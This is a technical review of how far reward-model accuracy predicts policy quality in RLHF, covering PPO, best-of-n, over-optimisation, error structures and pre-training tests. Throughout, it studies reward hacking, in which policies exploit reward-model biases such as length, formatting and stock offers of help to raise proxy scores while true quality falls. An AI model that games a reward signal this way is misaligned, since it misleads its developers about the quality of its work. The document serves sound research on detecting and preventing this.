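In seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained by the answer-only judge reached a higher peak rating than the one trained by the thinking judge. The exception was the smallest policy, with 0.6 billion parameters. The lead averaged 126 points over all eight settings, and its 95% interval excluded zero in five of the seven. Policies trained by thinking judges also over-optimised more, losing an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for policies trained by answer-only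 judges.

In one run with a thinking judge, the policy's rating by its own judge rose from 1808 to 1972 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating by the gold judge fell from 803 to 501.

The reversal also appeared between checkpoints of a single judge. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter thinking judge every 50 training steps. Its accuracy rose from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 79.2% checkpoint trained a better policy than the 82.3% one. This is a single comparison, and the example of nine reward models shows how often a model with a 3-point lead in accuracy can train the worse policy by chance.

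Judge size had a more regular effect. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the best five ratings averaged 1467 for an answer-only judge of the same size, 1513 for one with 8 billion parameters, and 1630 for one with 14 billion. Among thinking judges, the one with 8 billion parameters (1488) did slightly better than the one with 14 billion (1437). In a linear fit to all 16 combinations, ratings rise by 136 points each time an answer-only judge doubles in size and by 176 each time the policy does.

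These gains from size are much larger than those reported by Ivison and colleagues or Hou and colleagues, and they come from creative writing, where a larger reward model seemed least useful. This may be partly because the gold judge labelled all the training data and belongs to the same model family as the reward models. A larger Qwen3 reward model can imitate a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge more closely without necessarily being better at judging stories.

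Raychev and colleagues warn that their main result depends on the gold judge. That judge is also answer-only, so it and the smaller answer-only judges may share preferences that thinking judges don't have. The researchers used a second judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, to compare 80 pairs of stories from the policies at their peaks. It preferred the story from the answer-only judge's policy in 42 pairs, which is close to even.

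Another reason for doubt is that 94% of the stories from the answer-only policy's peak began with the same line in the setting where judge and policy both had 4 billion parameters. The gold judge compared two stories at a time, so it couldn't penalise repetition across stories. Also, the answer-only judges learned through supervised fine-tuning and the thinking judges through GRPO, so the experiment can't show that reasoning itself caused the difference.

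### Who or what served as gold

Some of the disagreement between these experiments comes from the standard they used to judge the policies.

| Experiment | Gold standard | Reward models | How the policy was optimised | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Another reward model from the same ten | 10 | Best-of-n, PPO | Spearman 0.75, 0.61 |
| Malik and colleagues | Standard tests | 113, 17 | Best-of-n, PPO | Pearson 0.87, then level above a score of about 50 |
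| Frick and colleagues | 12,190 human votes | 9 | DPO | Pearson 0.77 |
| Kim and colleagues | Correctness of maths answers | 14 | Best-of-n, PPO | r² above 0.83 with PPO for one design |
| Ma and colleagues | A language model with the user's criteria | 6 | Best-of-n, PPO | Spearman 0.26, 0.37 |
| Chen and colleagues | Reward models with 70–78% accuracy | Checkpoints for three qualities | PPO | Moderate accuracy best |
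| Raychev and colleagues | A judge trained on Reddit votes | Judges of two kinds and five sizes | Online DPO | Less accurate kind better in 7 of 8 settings |

Wen and colleagues tested accuracy under the most favourable conditions. The gold model that judged the policies also labelled the validation pairs, so the labels matched the gold standard perfectly. In practice, a developer's validation labels come from a few labellers, while the policy has to please its users. Accuracy can fail to predict policy quality when the labels and the gold standard come from different sources. Frick and colleagues found that accuracy on Arena votes predicted Arena scores, but accuracy on RewardBench's labels didn't.

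A reward model or judge used as the gold standard, with 70–80% accuracy, can reliably tell a collapsed policy from a healthy one. It is much less reliable for deciding which of two good policies is better, and the reversals that Chen and colleagues and Raychev and colleagues reported depend on such decisions. Ma and colleagues found that their gold model agreed with people on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs, but they had built those pairs to differ clearly on the user's criteria. The answers of a 0.5-billion-parameter policy may be harder to tell apart.

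Correctness is the clearest gold standard, but it is available mainly for tasks where a developer could train on a rule instead of a reward model. Human votes come closest to what the developer wants, though voters also reward style. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for the length and formatting of answers, the correlation with PPE's human votes fell slightly, and the correlation with its checkable answers didn't change. None of the seven experiments had people judge policies trained with PPO.

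## Why equally accurate reward models can train different policies

Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, but the damage a mistake does in policy training depends on which answers it concerns, how often the policy writes them, and how far apart the reward model scores them. Experiments have shown three reasons equally accurate reward models can train different policies: their mistakes may follow a pattern, the validation pairs may not resemble the policy's answers, and the scores may barely vary across those answers. Other work shows, mainly through proofs, that a reward model with a tiny average error can still train a terrible policy and that some mistakes can speed up training. None of the experiments measures how much each factor contributes to an ordinary PPO run.

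### If the mistakes were random

The simplest case treats a reward model's score as the gold reward plus random noise. Wen and colleagues worked out what accuracy would mean here, assuming that the gold reward and the noise are independent and normally distributed with mean zero.

Let s be the standard deviation of the gold reward and σ the standard deviation of the noise. For a pair of answers, let G be the difference between their gold rewards and N the difference between their noise terms. The reward model orders the pair correctly when G and G + N have the same sign. Wen and colleagues wrote the probability of this as an integral and solved it numerically, but a geometric argument gives an exact formula.

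Plot each pair as a point, with G/s on the horizontal axis and N/σ on the vertical axis. The two coordinates are independent and equally spread, so the points scatter evenly in all directions around the centre. The true order of the answers flips at the vertical line G = 0. The reward model's order flips at the line G + N = 0, which is tilted from the vertical by an angle θ with tan θ = σ/s. The reward model is wrong only for points between the two lines. These fill two wedges of angle θ out of a full circle, so

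accuracy = 1 - θ/π = 1 - arctan(σ/s)/π.

With bell curves, answers that score c above average have a gold reward that is on average c × s²/(s² + σ²) above average. That fraction equals cos²θ, so the share of the reward model's gain that is real is

cos²(π(1 - accuracy)).

| Accuracy | Noise relative to gold reward (σ/s) | Share of the score gain that is real | Gold gain from best-of-n, compared with selecting by gold reward |
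|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.08 | 10% | 31% |
| 70% | 1.38 | 35% | 59% |
| 75% | 1.00 | 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 0.73 | 65% | 81% |
| 90% | 0.32 | 90% | 95% |

The last column is higher than the third because noisy scores are more spread out, so best-of-n sampling finds higher ones. The last column equals cos θ for any n.

Accuracy here means agreement with the true order, so a developer should first correct the measured figure for label errors. For example, the InstructGPT project measured 72%, which corresponds to about 82% after correction. The correction raises the estimated share of the gain that is real from 41% to 71%.

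Random noise also does little harm in training with a KL penalty. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact formula for the gold reward that a policy loses by training on a reward model instead of on the gold reward, assuming that training reaches the best possible policy for a given penalty. Under this formula, the loss is zero if the reward model's errors are independent of the gold reward. However, the policy has to move further from the reference model to reach the same gold reward. With Gaussian noise at 75% accuracy, the KL divergence is twice as large as when training on the gold reward.

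Real reward models don't fit this picture well. Wen and colleagues compared the expected curve with their best-of-n results, and some reward models fell far from it. They also looked at how the gold reward changed as n grew. When the gold model was trained on clean labels, the gold reward hardly dropped, whichever reward model chose the responses. When the gold model was trained on data with 15% of the labels flipped, the gold reward fell clearly for nearly all the reward models, although their accuracy was similar. Random noise alone can't make the gold reward fall, so the mistakes in the second case were not all random.

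### A feature that the reward model always overrates

Suppose that 10% of a policy's answers end with an offer of further help, independently of their quality. A reward model scores every answer with the offer above every answer without it, and otherwise ranks answers perfectly.

In 18% of random pairs (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), exactly one answer contains the offer. In half of those pairs, the answer with the offer is the worse one. The reward model is therefore wrong on 9% of pairs, and its accuracy is 91%.

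Best-of-16 sampling picks an answer with the offer whenever at least one of the 16 has it, which happens on 1 - 0.9¹⁶, or 81%, of prompts. If only one answer has the offer, the reward model picks it however bad it is. The table compares this bias with random noise at the same accuracy. Gains are in standard deviations of the gold reward, and choosing by the gold reward would gain 1.77.

| Reward model's mistakes | Accuracy | Gold gain from best-of-16 |
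|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 91% | 1.70 |
| Overrates the offer, which doesn't affect quality | 91% | 0.68 |
| Overrates the offer, which lowers quality by one standard deviation | 86% | -0.04 |

In the last row, best-of-16 sampling does slightly worse than picking an answer at random, although the accuracy is only 5 points lower. If the errors were random noise, a reward model with 86% accuracy would still allow about 91% of the possible gain.

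PPO can go further than choosing among existing answers by teaching the policy to add the offer every time. Raising the share of such answers from 10% to 100% requires a KL divergence of only log 10, or 2.3. At the penalty coefficient of 0.05 that Ivison and colleagues used, this lowers the reward by 0.12, which a modest score advantage easily outweighs.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found real features of this kind. Their policies trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for good summaries wrote ones that were too long. Their assistant policies overused formulaic answer formats. Combining the scores of five reward models reduced over-optimisation in general but did not remove these habits, because all five had the same biases.

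Averaging removes only the errors that differ between reward models. Under the noise model, averaging five reward models with 75% accuracy and independent errors would give 87% accuracy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, as the number of reward models n grows, a policy trained on their average approaches the result of training on the gold reward at a rate of 1/√n. Their proof assumes that the reward models' errors cancel out on average, which fails if all of them overrate an offer of help.

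### Validation pairs that don't resemble the policy's answers

A reward model's accuracy on one set of answers may be a poor guide to its accuracy on another. Razin and colleagues trained reward models on different mixtures of UltraFeedback answers and the policy's own answers. The model trained only on UltraFeedback's answers was 76% accurate on UltraFeedback and 59% accurate on the policy's answers. The model trained only on the policy's answers was 63% accurate on UltraFeedback and 66% accurate on the policy's answers. A developer who validated on UltraFeedback would choose the first model by 13 points, although it is 7 points worse on the answers it has to score when the policy's training begins. Reward models with this profile trained policies poorly and tended to cause over-optimisation.

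Wen and colleagues probably saw no consistent benefit from validating on the policy's answers because their reward models all learned from the same answers, with different numbers of flipped labels. A change of answers would affect them all in a similar way. Razin and colleagues' reward models learned from different answers from one another.

Reward models trained on the same preference pairs can still diverge. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. For each of three tasks, the team then trained five reward models from each language model, again with different seeds, for a total of 25 reward models per size.

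The 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. At the largest size, accuracy averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on helpful conversation (standard deviation 0.6 points).

Eisenstein and colleagues then let each reward model choose the best of up to 64 answers and had the others score its choices. The others always scored these choices lower than the model that made them. The difference was modest between reward models from the same pretraining run and much larger between those from different runs, and it didn't disappear with larger reward models. When two reward models from different pretraining runs chose the best of the same 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

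Such frequent disagreement isn't surprising on its own. Under the noise model, two reward models with 70% accuracy and independent errors would also disagree often, because their scores would have a correlation of only 0.35. The effect of the pretraining run is more informative because it shows that some of a reward model's errors come from what its base model learned in pretraining, and that the preference pairs neither reveal nor correct them.

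This also affects experiments that use one reward model to check another. Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on halves of a dataset, but both models had the same pretraining data. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore think that comparing them may have understated how far the policy exploited the reward model it was trained on.

Every 2,000 PPO steps, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The pairs agreed less as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak or the reward models came from different pretraining runs. A reward model's accuracy on the starting policy's answers can therefore differ from its accuracy on answers the policy gives later in training.

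Banerjee and colleagues found disagreement between ten reward models that shared a frozen base model and differed only in their output layers, which had 20,480 trainable weights in total. The variance of the ten scores was above 3.8 for more than half of the preferred answers in RewardBench and above 10 for some. The gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers also varied across the ten models, so the models didn't differ only by a constant.

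The wide range of variances matters because the noise model assumes that every score is equally noisy. If some scores are noisier than others, the highest score often belongs to a noisy answer. Banerjee and colleagues illustrate this with three answers, of which the worst has the noisiest score. Over 1,000 random draws of the scores, a policy optimised on them did worse than random choice 39% of the time. When the optimisation took the noise levels into account, the rate fell to 0.15%.

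They also measured how often ordinary PPO lowered a policy's gold reward. With GPT-2 and the ten reward models, this happened in 29% of runs, compared with 5% when the KL penalty grew with the disagreement between the reward models. In six other setups, where a language model supplied a range of plausible scores and the training code drew one at random, ordinary PPO lowered gold reward in 18% to 48% of runs, depending on the setup. An unchanged policy would score below its starting reward about half the time by chance, so PPO achieved almost nothing in the worst of these setups.

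### Why a small average error doesn't limit the damage

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that low training error in a reward model does not guarantee a good policy, meaning one with low regret. The proof uses Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an agent that takes a sequence of actions. A simpler version with one prompt and a finite list of answers is enough to show when a guarantee exists and when it fails.

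Let d be the probability of an answer in the training data, and let ε be the reward model's average error in score over that data. An answer with probability d contributes d times its own error to the average, so its error can't exceed ε/d. A policy that always writes the reward model's favourite answer loses the most when the reward model overrates that answer and underrates the truly best one. The regret is therefore at most

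ε/d_min,

where d_min is the probability of the rarest answer in the data. With ten equally common answers and an average error of 0.01, the regret is at most 0.1. If the rarest answer appears once in a million examples, the limit is 10,000, which is useless for gold rewards that run from 0 to 1.

In a constructed worst case, a reward model is exactly right about every answer except one. That answer has a probability of one in a million, the lowest gold reward (0) and the highest score (2). The model's average error is 0.000002, and it orders more than 99.999% of random pairs correctly, but the policy that maximises its score always writes the worst answer. A language model can write an enormous number of answers, nearly all of them much rarer than one in a million, so the condition for a useful guarantee can't hold in practice.

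A KL penalty doesn't remove the problem. The best policy for a given penalty coefficient β multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 0.05, an answer that scores 1 point above all the others has its odds multiplied by e²⁰, or 485 million. If the starting policy writes this answer once in 100 million attempts, a validation set of ordinary size almost certainly wouldn't contain it, but the best policy writes it 83% of the time.

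These results describe a perfectly optimised policy, and PPO runs usually stop well short of that. In experiments on summarisation and safety, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that neither PPO nor GRPO came near the highest reward possible at a given KL divergence, while best-of-n sampling almost reached it. PPO also learns only from answers that the policy samples, so an answer that appears once in 100 million attempts may never come up in training.

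A theorem in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) supports this more optimistic view. If the reward model and the gold reward disagree only about answers that the starting policy rarely writes, the policies trained on each stay close together for a limited time. The maximum probability that the starting policy can give those answers shrinks exponentially with training time. The theorem covers a simplified policy and exact gradients, so developers can't use it to determine how many PPO steps are safe.

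Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that, for rewards within a fixed range, the gold reward lost is at most a constant times the spread of the gold reward times the typical error in the scores, measured over the starting policy's own answers. The constant depends on the KL penalty. Validation accuracy doesn't measure this error, because it ignores the size of the score gaps between answers and is usually computed on other models' answers.

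Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that the error in a reward model's scores can grow without limit even when the Bradley–Terry loss is as low as possible. For example, if labellers always prefer one answer to another, widening the gap between the two answers' scores always lowers the loss, even if the first answer is only slightly better.

### Scores that barely vary over the policy's answers

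A reward model can also be perfectly accurate and still train a policy very slowly. If it gives nearly the same score to every answer the policy is likely to write, no answer scores much higher or lower than expected, so PPO hardly changes the policy.

Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, which is half the average squared gap between the scores of two answers sampled from the policy. They prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

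(reward variance)^(-1/3).

If the reward variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is therefore ten times longer. This holds for both the reward model's own score and the gold reward, no matter how accurate the reward model is. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small learning steps.

The effect is easiest to calculate for a policy that has one adjustable number for each whole answer. Each update then changes an answer's number by an amount proportional to

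probability of the answer × (its score - the policy's average score).

Suppose a policy writes four answers equally often, with gold rewards of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Reward model A ranks them perfectly but scores them 0.900, 0.901, 0.902 and 0.903, because it uses the rest of its range for nonsense that the policy never writes. Reward model B scores them 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0.9, so it gets three of the six pairs wrong. At the start of training, the gold reward rises 200 times faster when the policy trains on B.

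Multiplying A's scores by 300 would solve the problem in this example. The developer would have to choose the factor from A's scores on the policy's own answers, because the nonsense in a broader set makes A's scores look well spread. GRPO removes some of this effect by rescaling the scores within each group of answers.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version of the example, using the same simple kind of policy. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to raise the gold reward and an almost completely inaccurate one that raises it quickly. They also found both fast and slow reward models at almost every level of accuracy, so the proof doesn't mean that accurate reward models are bad for training.

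They tested the theory on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia language model, using the reward model ArmoRM as the gold reward and RLOO to train the policy. Besides the five reward models trained on different mixtures of answers, they made an artificial one by squeezing the gold reward's scores closer together without changing their order. They put all the scores on a common scale before comparing them.

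| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% policy answers | 0.63 | 66.0% |
| Trained on 75% policy answers | 0.62 | 65.6% |
| Trained on 50% policy answers | 0.56 | 64.0% |
| Trained on 25% policy answers | 0.44 | 61.6% |
| Trained on 0% policy answers | 0.31 | 58.7% |
| Gold reward, squeezed | 0.11 | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.26 | 100% |

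Training on the squeezed gold reward raised the true gold reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, an imperfect reward model worked better than the gold reward. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and sometimes fell. Policies trained on the more accurate reward models usually reached a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence.

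After one epoch, the rise in gold reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, 0.94 with the average of variance and accuracy, and -0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. These figures come from only six reward models, and the negative correlation is largely due to the artificial one. Among the five trained reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's answers rise and fall together, so only the artificial one separates their effects. The experiment shows that low variance can slow training, but not how often it does so with the reward models developers use.

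Reward variance depends on both the policy and the reward model, so the best reward model can change with the policy. Razin and colleagues tested this with four public reward models and several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies. The reward model that raised the gold reward most differed from policy to policy, and it wasn't always the most accurate one. High variance alone didn't make a reward model the best either. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest variance for every policy. The reward it assigned rose the most during training, but the gold reward didn't rise to match because the model's accuracy was low.

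Reward variance does not affect best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-n sampling. This may be one reason accuracy predicts best-of-n results better than it predicts PPO results.

### Mistakes that help

Shang and colleagues, from the same group at Princeton, study how each kind of reward model mistake affects training. They analyse a policy with a single prompt, exact gradients and a simple formula for each answer's probability. Their main result is that an answer gains probability only if its score is above the policy's average and the policy already writes it often enough.

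| Mistake | Effect on the gold reward |
|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best answer | Harmful, because the policy can learn to write the bad answer |
| A bad answer that the policy often writes gets a middling score | Harmful, because the policy can get stuck on it |
| An answer gets a wrong score that is below the policy's average | Usually harmless, unless it is the best answer |
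| An answer that the policy almost never writes gets a wrong score | Harmless |
| A mediocre answer that the policy often writes gets a low score | Can be helpful |

The last row follows from the update formula. Suppose the best answer has a gold reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1%. A mediocre answer has a gold reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and many bad answers with a gold reward of -1 share the remaining 79%. The policy's average reward is -0.62. If the policy trains on the gold reward, the first update pushes the best answer up by 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 and the mediocre one by 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284. The mediocre answer gains probability so quickly that the best answer's probability falls.

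Now suppose a reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer -1. The average drops to -0.98, and only the best answer scores above that, so the policy moves straight towards the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. The delay depends on how much the two answers have in common. If they share many features, learning the mediocre answer also makes the best one more likely, and the policy may not get stuck at all. Good and mediocre answers to the same prompt often share features, so the effect is probably weaker in language models than in this example.

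The direct evidence comes from rule-based rewards. Shang and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit could teach it only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward taught it both. When the two instructions were about equally easy, both rewards worked. In some exceptions, the model quickly learned an easy and a hard instruction with partial credit even though the all-or-nothing reward failed.

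For learned reward models, Shang and colleagues tested the classification indirectly by changing which mistakes count against accuracy. Their harm-aware accuracy doesn't count a mistake if every rejected answer scores below the policy's average for that prompt. Suppose the preferred answer scores 0.2, the rejected one 0.5, and the policy's answers average 0.9. Ordinary accuracy counts this as a mistake, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't because training would push the policy away from both answers.

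They trained each of four language models with 13 reward models and used ArmoRM as the gold reward. Ranking the reward models by harm-aware accuracy usually came closer to their ranking by results after training, and choosing a reward model this way usually lost less gold reward. The improvement also appeared with a different set of prompts, a different gold reward model and a GPT model as judge. But the rank correlation stayed below 0.4 for every version of accuracy and was sometimes negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation must reach about 0.55 to be distinguishable from chance, so the evidence for any single policy is weak.

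Shang and colleagues also tried giving less weight to pairs whose answers the policy was unlikely to write. This didn't consistently help, so mistakes about unlikely answers are probably not the main reason accuracy predicted these runs so poorly.

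## Tests to run before committing to a full PPO run

A full PPO run is the only complete test of a reward model, but it can take days, and each candidate needs its own run. Four quicker tests can remove weak candidates first. The resource estimates below are rough and assume a comparison of three candidates.

| Test | What it catches | What it misses | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 300 pairs of the starting policy's answers | A reward model that does much worse on these answers than on the validation pairs | Differences below about 5 points, and answers that appear only later in training | 900 human judgements and a few GPU-minutes |
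| Edits that shouldn't change the preference | Reliance on length, formatting or wording | Mistakes about content | A few thousand rewrites by a language model |
| Best-of-16 sampling on 500 prompts | Systematic mistakes on answers that the policy writes fairly often | Mistakes on rare answers | 8,000 generated answers and 1,500 comparisons by a judge |
| Short PPO pilot | Over-optimisation and slow learning | Problems that appear late or only with a larger policy | Perhaps a tenth of a full run per candidate |

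### Accuracy on the policy's own answers

The developer takes a few hundred prompts of the kind PPO will use, samples two answers to each from the starting policy, and has three people label every pair. If the reward model is 68% accurate on 300 pairs, the 95% confidence interval is ±5.3 points. That is precise enough to detect a drop as large as the 17 points Razin and colleagues measured, but not to rank two reward models with similar accuracy.

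Starting with unlabelled pairs reduces the number of labels needed to rank the candidates. All the candidates can score 1,500 pairs in minutes. If two of them disagree on 300 pairs, labelling only those 300 gives the same comparison as labelling all 1,500. Measuring absolute accuracy still requires labelling a random sample.

Labels cost almost nothing for prompts with checkable answers. For the checkable part of PPE, Frick and colleagues kept mainly prompts for which 10% to 90% of the answers were correct, and made five pairs per prompt, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. These pairs are much harder than those in RewardBench. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, which scored 89.0% on RewardBench, chose the correct answer in 61% of them, and the best reward model in the comparison reached 69%. A drop in accuracy on such pairs isn't enough reason to reject a candidate, but a much larger drop than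 the other candidates show is a warning sign.

This test is most useful when the candidates were trained on different data, since Wen and colleagues saw no consistent benefit when the candidates were trained on the same answers. The same scores also show how much each candidate's ratings vary across the policy's answers, which affects how fast PPO can learn from that candidate.

### Edits that shouldn't change the preference

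A language model can rewrite the labelled pairs without changing which answer is better, for example by paraphrasing both answers, lengthening the worse one without adding content, or formatting the worse one with headings and bullet points. The developer then counts how many correct choices each reward model reverses. Paraphrasing gives a baseline, since some pairs have nearly equal scores and will flip after any change. If lengthening reverses many more choices than paraphrasing does, this suggests that the reward model rewards length, which PPO can exploit.

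*reWordBench* (2025) provides 28 such transformations for RewardBench and an instruction for paraphrasing an answer without changing its style or meaning. The transformations that imitate everyday noise may not preserve meaning perfectly, as *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) points out. A person should therefore read a sample of the edited pairs before relying on the count.

Counting reversals misses pairs that the reward model still orders correctly but with less confidence. If an edit shrinks the reward gap from 1.5 to 0.4, the Bradley–Terry probability falls from 0.82 to 0.60, but accuracy doesn't change. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures this drop in confidence for every pair, then divides the average drop by the standard deviation of the drops to get an effect size.

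To check whether the loss could be due to chance, they randomly flip the sign of each pair's loss many times and recompute the test statistic each time. If the edit had no systematic effect, a gain would be as likely as a loss, so the real statistic should look like the flipped ones. If 4 of 999 random versions match or exceed the real one, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. They also correct for the number of tests, because testing ten kinds of edit at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm about 40% of the time if the tests were independent.

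Five of the ten edits change the prompt, for example by adding typos or an irrelevant web link. The other five change the answers, for example by swapping in synonyms, lengthening them or translating them. Zang and colleagues applied all ten to 26 reward models on RM-Bench. On its chat prompts, confidence fell significantly for 22 of the 26 models after translation and for 20 after synonym changes. Skywork's second-series reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, which leads RewardBench 2, had effects of 0.55 for translation and 0.45 for synonyms. Its confidence rose when the answers were longer or had more formatting. Confidence fell much less on maths and code than on chat and safety.

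A reward model can be robust to these edits without being accurate. Starling-RM-34B showed no significant loss on any of the ten edits, but it had scored only 67.1% on RM-Bench and 62.9% on PPE's human preferences. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would also pass the robustness test. A developer whose users all write in English can ignore the translation result.

Zang and colleagues also tested whether their measure predicts PPO results. They chose five reward models with small losses of confidence and five with large ones, and used each to train two policies from Llama 3 8B. One policy trained normally, and the other trained on edited prompts with instructions to write in the altered styles. GPT-5 then compared the two policies' answers, ignoring style. The policy trained on edited prompts won less often when the reward model's loss of confidence was larger, with a Spearman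 correlation of -0.88.

The correlation across the ten reward models is strong, but five were chosen from each extreme, which makes it look stronger than it would be among typical candidates. Each policy also competed only against another trained with the same reward model, so the result shows which reward models do worse when prompts and styles vary, but not which ones train the best policies.

Probing is another check that takes little compute. It uses classifiers to test how well a reward model represents qualities such as harmlessness. Huo and colleagues report that their classifiers' results correlate strongly with policy quality after PPO. Each classifier needs about 10,000 to 15,000 rated answers, which public datasets supply.

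### Best-of-n sampling with an independent judge

In this test, the developer samples 16 answers from the policy for each of 500 prompts, takes the one each reward model scores highest, and has a separate judge compare it with an ordinary answer from the policy. The judge should come from a different model family and be trained on different preference data, because a judge that shares a reward model's biases could prefer the same bad answers. For maths or code, a program that checks the answer is a better judge. If the judge is a model, people should label about 100 of the comparisons to check its judgements.

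The 16 answers also show what happens at smaller n. Ranked from the lowest score (1) to the highest (16), the answer at rank j is the best of n randomly chosen answers with probability

C(j - 1, n - 1)/C(16, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With n = 4, for example, the top answer wins a quarter of the time. Averaging the judge's scores with these weights gives a whole curve from one set of samples. Gao and colleagues used an estimator of this kind for their best-of-n curves.

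A larger n moves the chosen answers further from the starting model. If a share u of the policy's answers score below a given answer, choosing the best of n multiplies that answer's probability by n × u^(n-1). Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the chosen answers gives the KL divergence stated earlier, log n - (n - 1)/n, which is 0.6 for n = 4, 1.8 for n = 16 and 2.5 for n = 32. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula is an upper limit. For example, if the policy can give only two equally likely answers, the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however large n is. For long answers the formula is almost exact. With n = 16 and no answer more likely than 1 in 100,000, the error is below 0.005.

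Beirami and colleagues also show that the answer chosen from n samples beats a fresh sample at most n/(n + 1) of the time, even by the reward model's own scores. For n = 16 the limit is 94%, and the win rate under an independent judge will normally be lower.

In a healthy result, the reward model's score and the judge's score both rise as n grows. *APLOT* (2025) uses a typical version of this test, with 300 prompts and a 27-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. Frick and colleagues ran it up to n = 32 and recorded both the highest score and the final score. On coding problems, many reward models had passed their peak before n = 32.

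A good best-of-n result doesn't guarantee a good PPO result, partly because the policy may write the worst answers too rarely for the test to find them. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. Two of them, with true quality 0.9 and 0.6, each appear 49% of the time. The third has true quality 0.4 and appears 2% of the time, but the reward model scores it highest because of an irrelevant feature. Best-of-n sampling with these numbers gives the following results.

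| Answers sampled | How often the bad answer wins | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.76 |
| 64 | 73% | 0.54 |
| Policy that always writes the highest-scoring answer | 100% | 0.40 |

Comparing only n = 1 with n = 16 would show a small improvement, but the full curve shows that quality starts falling at n = 4 or earlier. If the bad answer appeared once in 10,000 attempts, it would turn up about once among the 8,000 sampled answers, and the test would almost certainly miss it. A PPO run that samples 1,024 answers at each of 200 steps would sample it about 20 times, and each time the update would make it more likely.

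PPO can also move the policy further than best-of-n sampling does. Frick and colleagues chose n = 32 partly because they expected it to change the output about as much as PPO. KL divergence is a poor scale for comparing the two methods, because PPO reaches a higher KL for the same progress. Gao and colleagues found the methods more alike when they plotted the gold reward against the reward model's score. On RewardBench 2, reward models from another family did badly in PPO but not in best-of-n, which is another reason to run a pilot.

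### A short PPO pilot

The pilot is a small version of the full run and should use the same reward model, prompts and KL penalty. Its policy is the smallest one that shares the final policy's family, tokenizer and post-training and can already write reasonable answers to the prompts. About ten times during the pilot, the developer saves a checkpoint, generates answers to the same 500 held-out prompts, and records the reward model's average score, the judge's score and the KL divergence.

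Both scores should rise early on. Over-optimisation begins when the judge's score falls while the reward model's score keeps rising. A widening gap isn't enough to show over-optimisation, because random errors alone can widen the gap while quality is still improving.

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes stopping a training job after its independent score has fallen twice in a row and keeping the best checkpoint. The rule is meant for companies that run many jobs on shared GPUs. It was tested in a simulation where 60% of the RLHF jobs peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then got worse. 98% of the jobs it stopped were over-optimising, and it stopped only 1.5% of the healthy jobs. A rule that stopped jobs once the training loss levelled off missed more than half of the over-optimising jobs and stopped a quarter of the healthy ones.

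The rule saved 24% of the planned compute with a check every 5% of the run, but less than 1% with a check every 30%. Waiting for four falls in a row almost never stopped a run, because the peak comes so late that few checks remain after it.

These figures come from simulated curves, and a real judge's scores may be noisier. If a policy's quality isn't changing and each check has independent noise, three consecutive scores will be in falling order one time in six, so a long pilot with frequent checks will often trigger the rule by accident. A safer rule also requires the judge's score to be significantly below its best value in a paired test on the same prompts.

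The pilot also suggests where to stop the full run, because in Gao and colleagues' experiments with two small policies, the gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both. Without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a run that reaches 4 at step 100 would reach about 16 at step 200. Adding a penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on PPO's other settings. The full run still needs its own checks, since results from two small policies may not hold for a much larger one.

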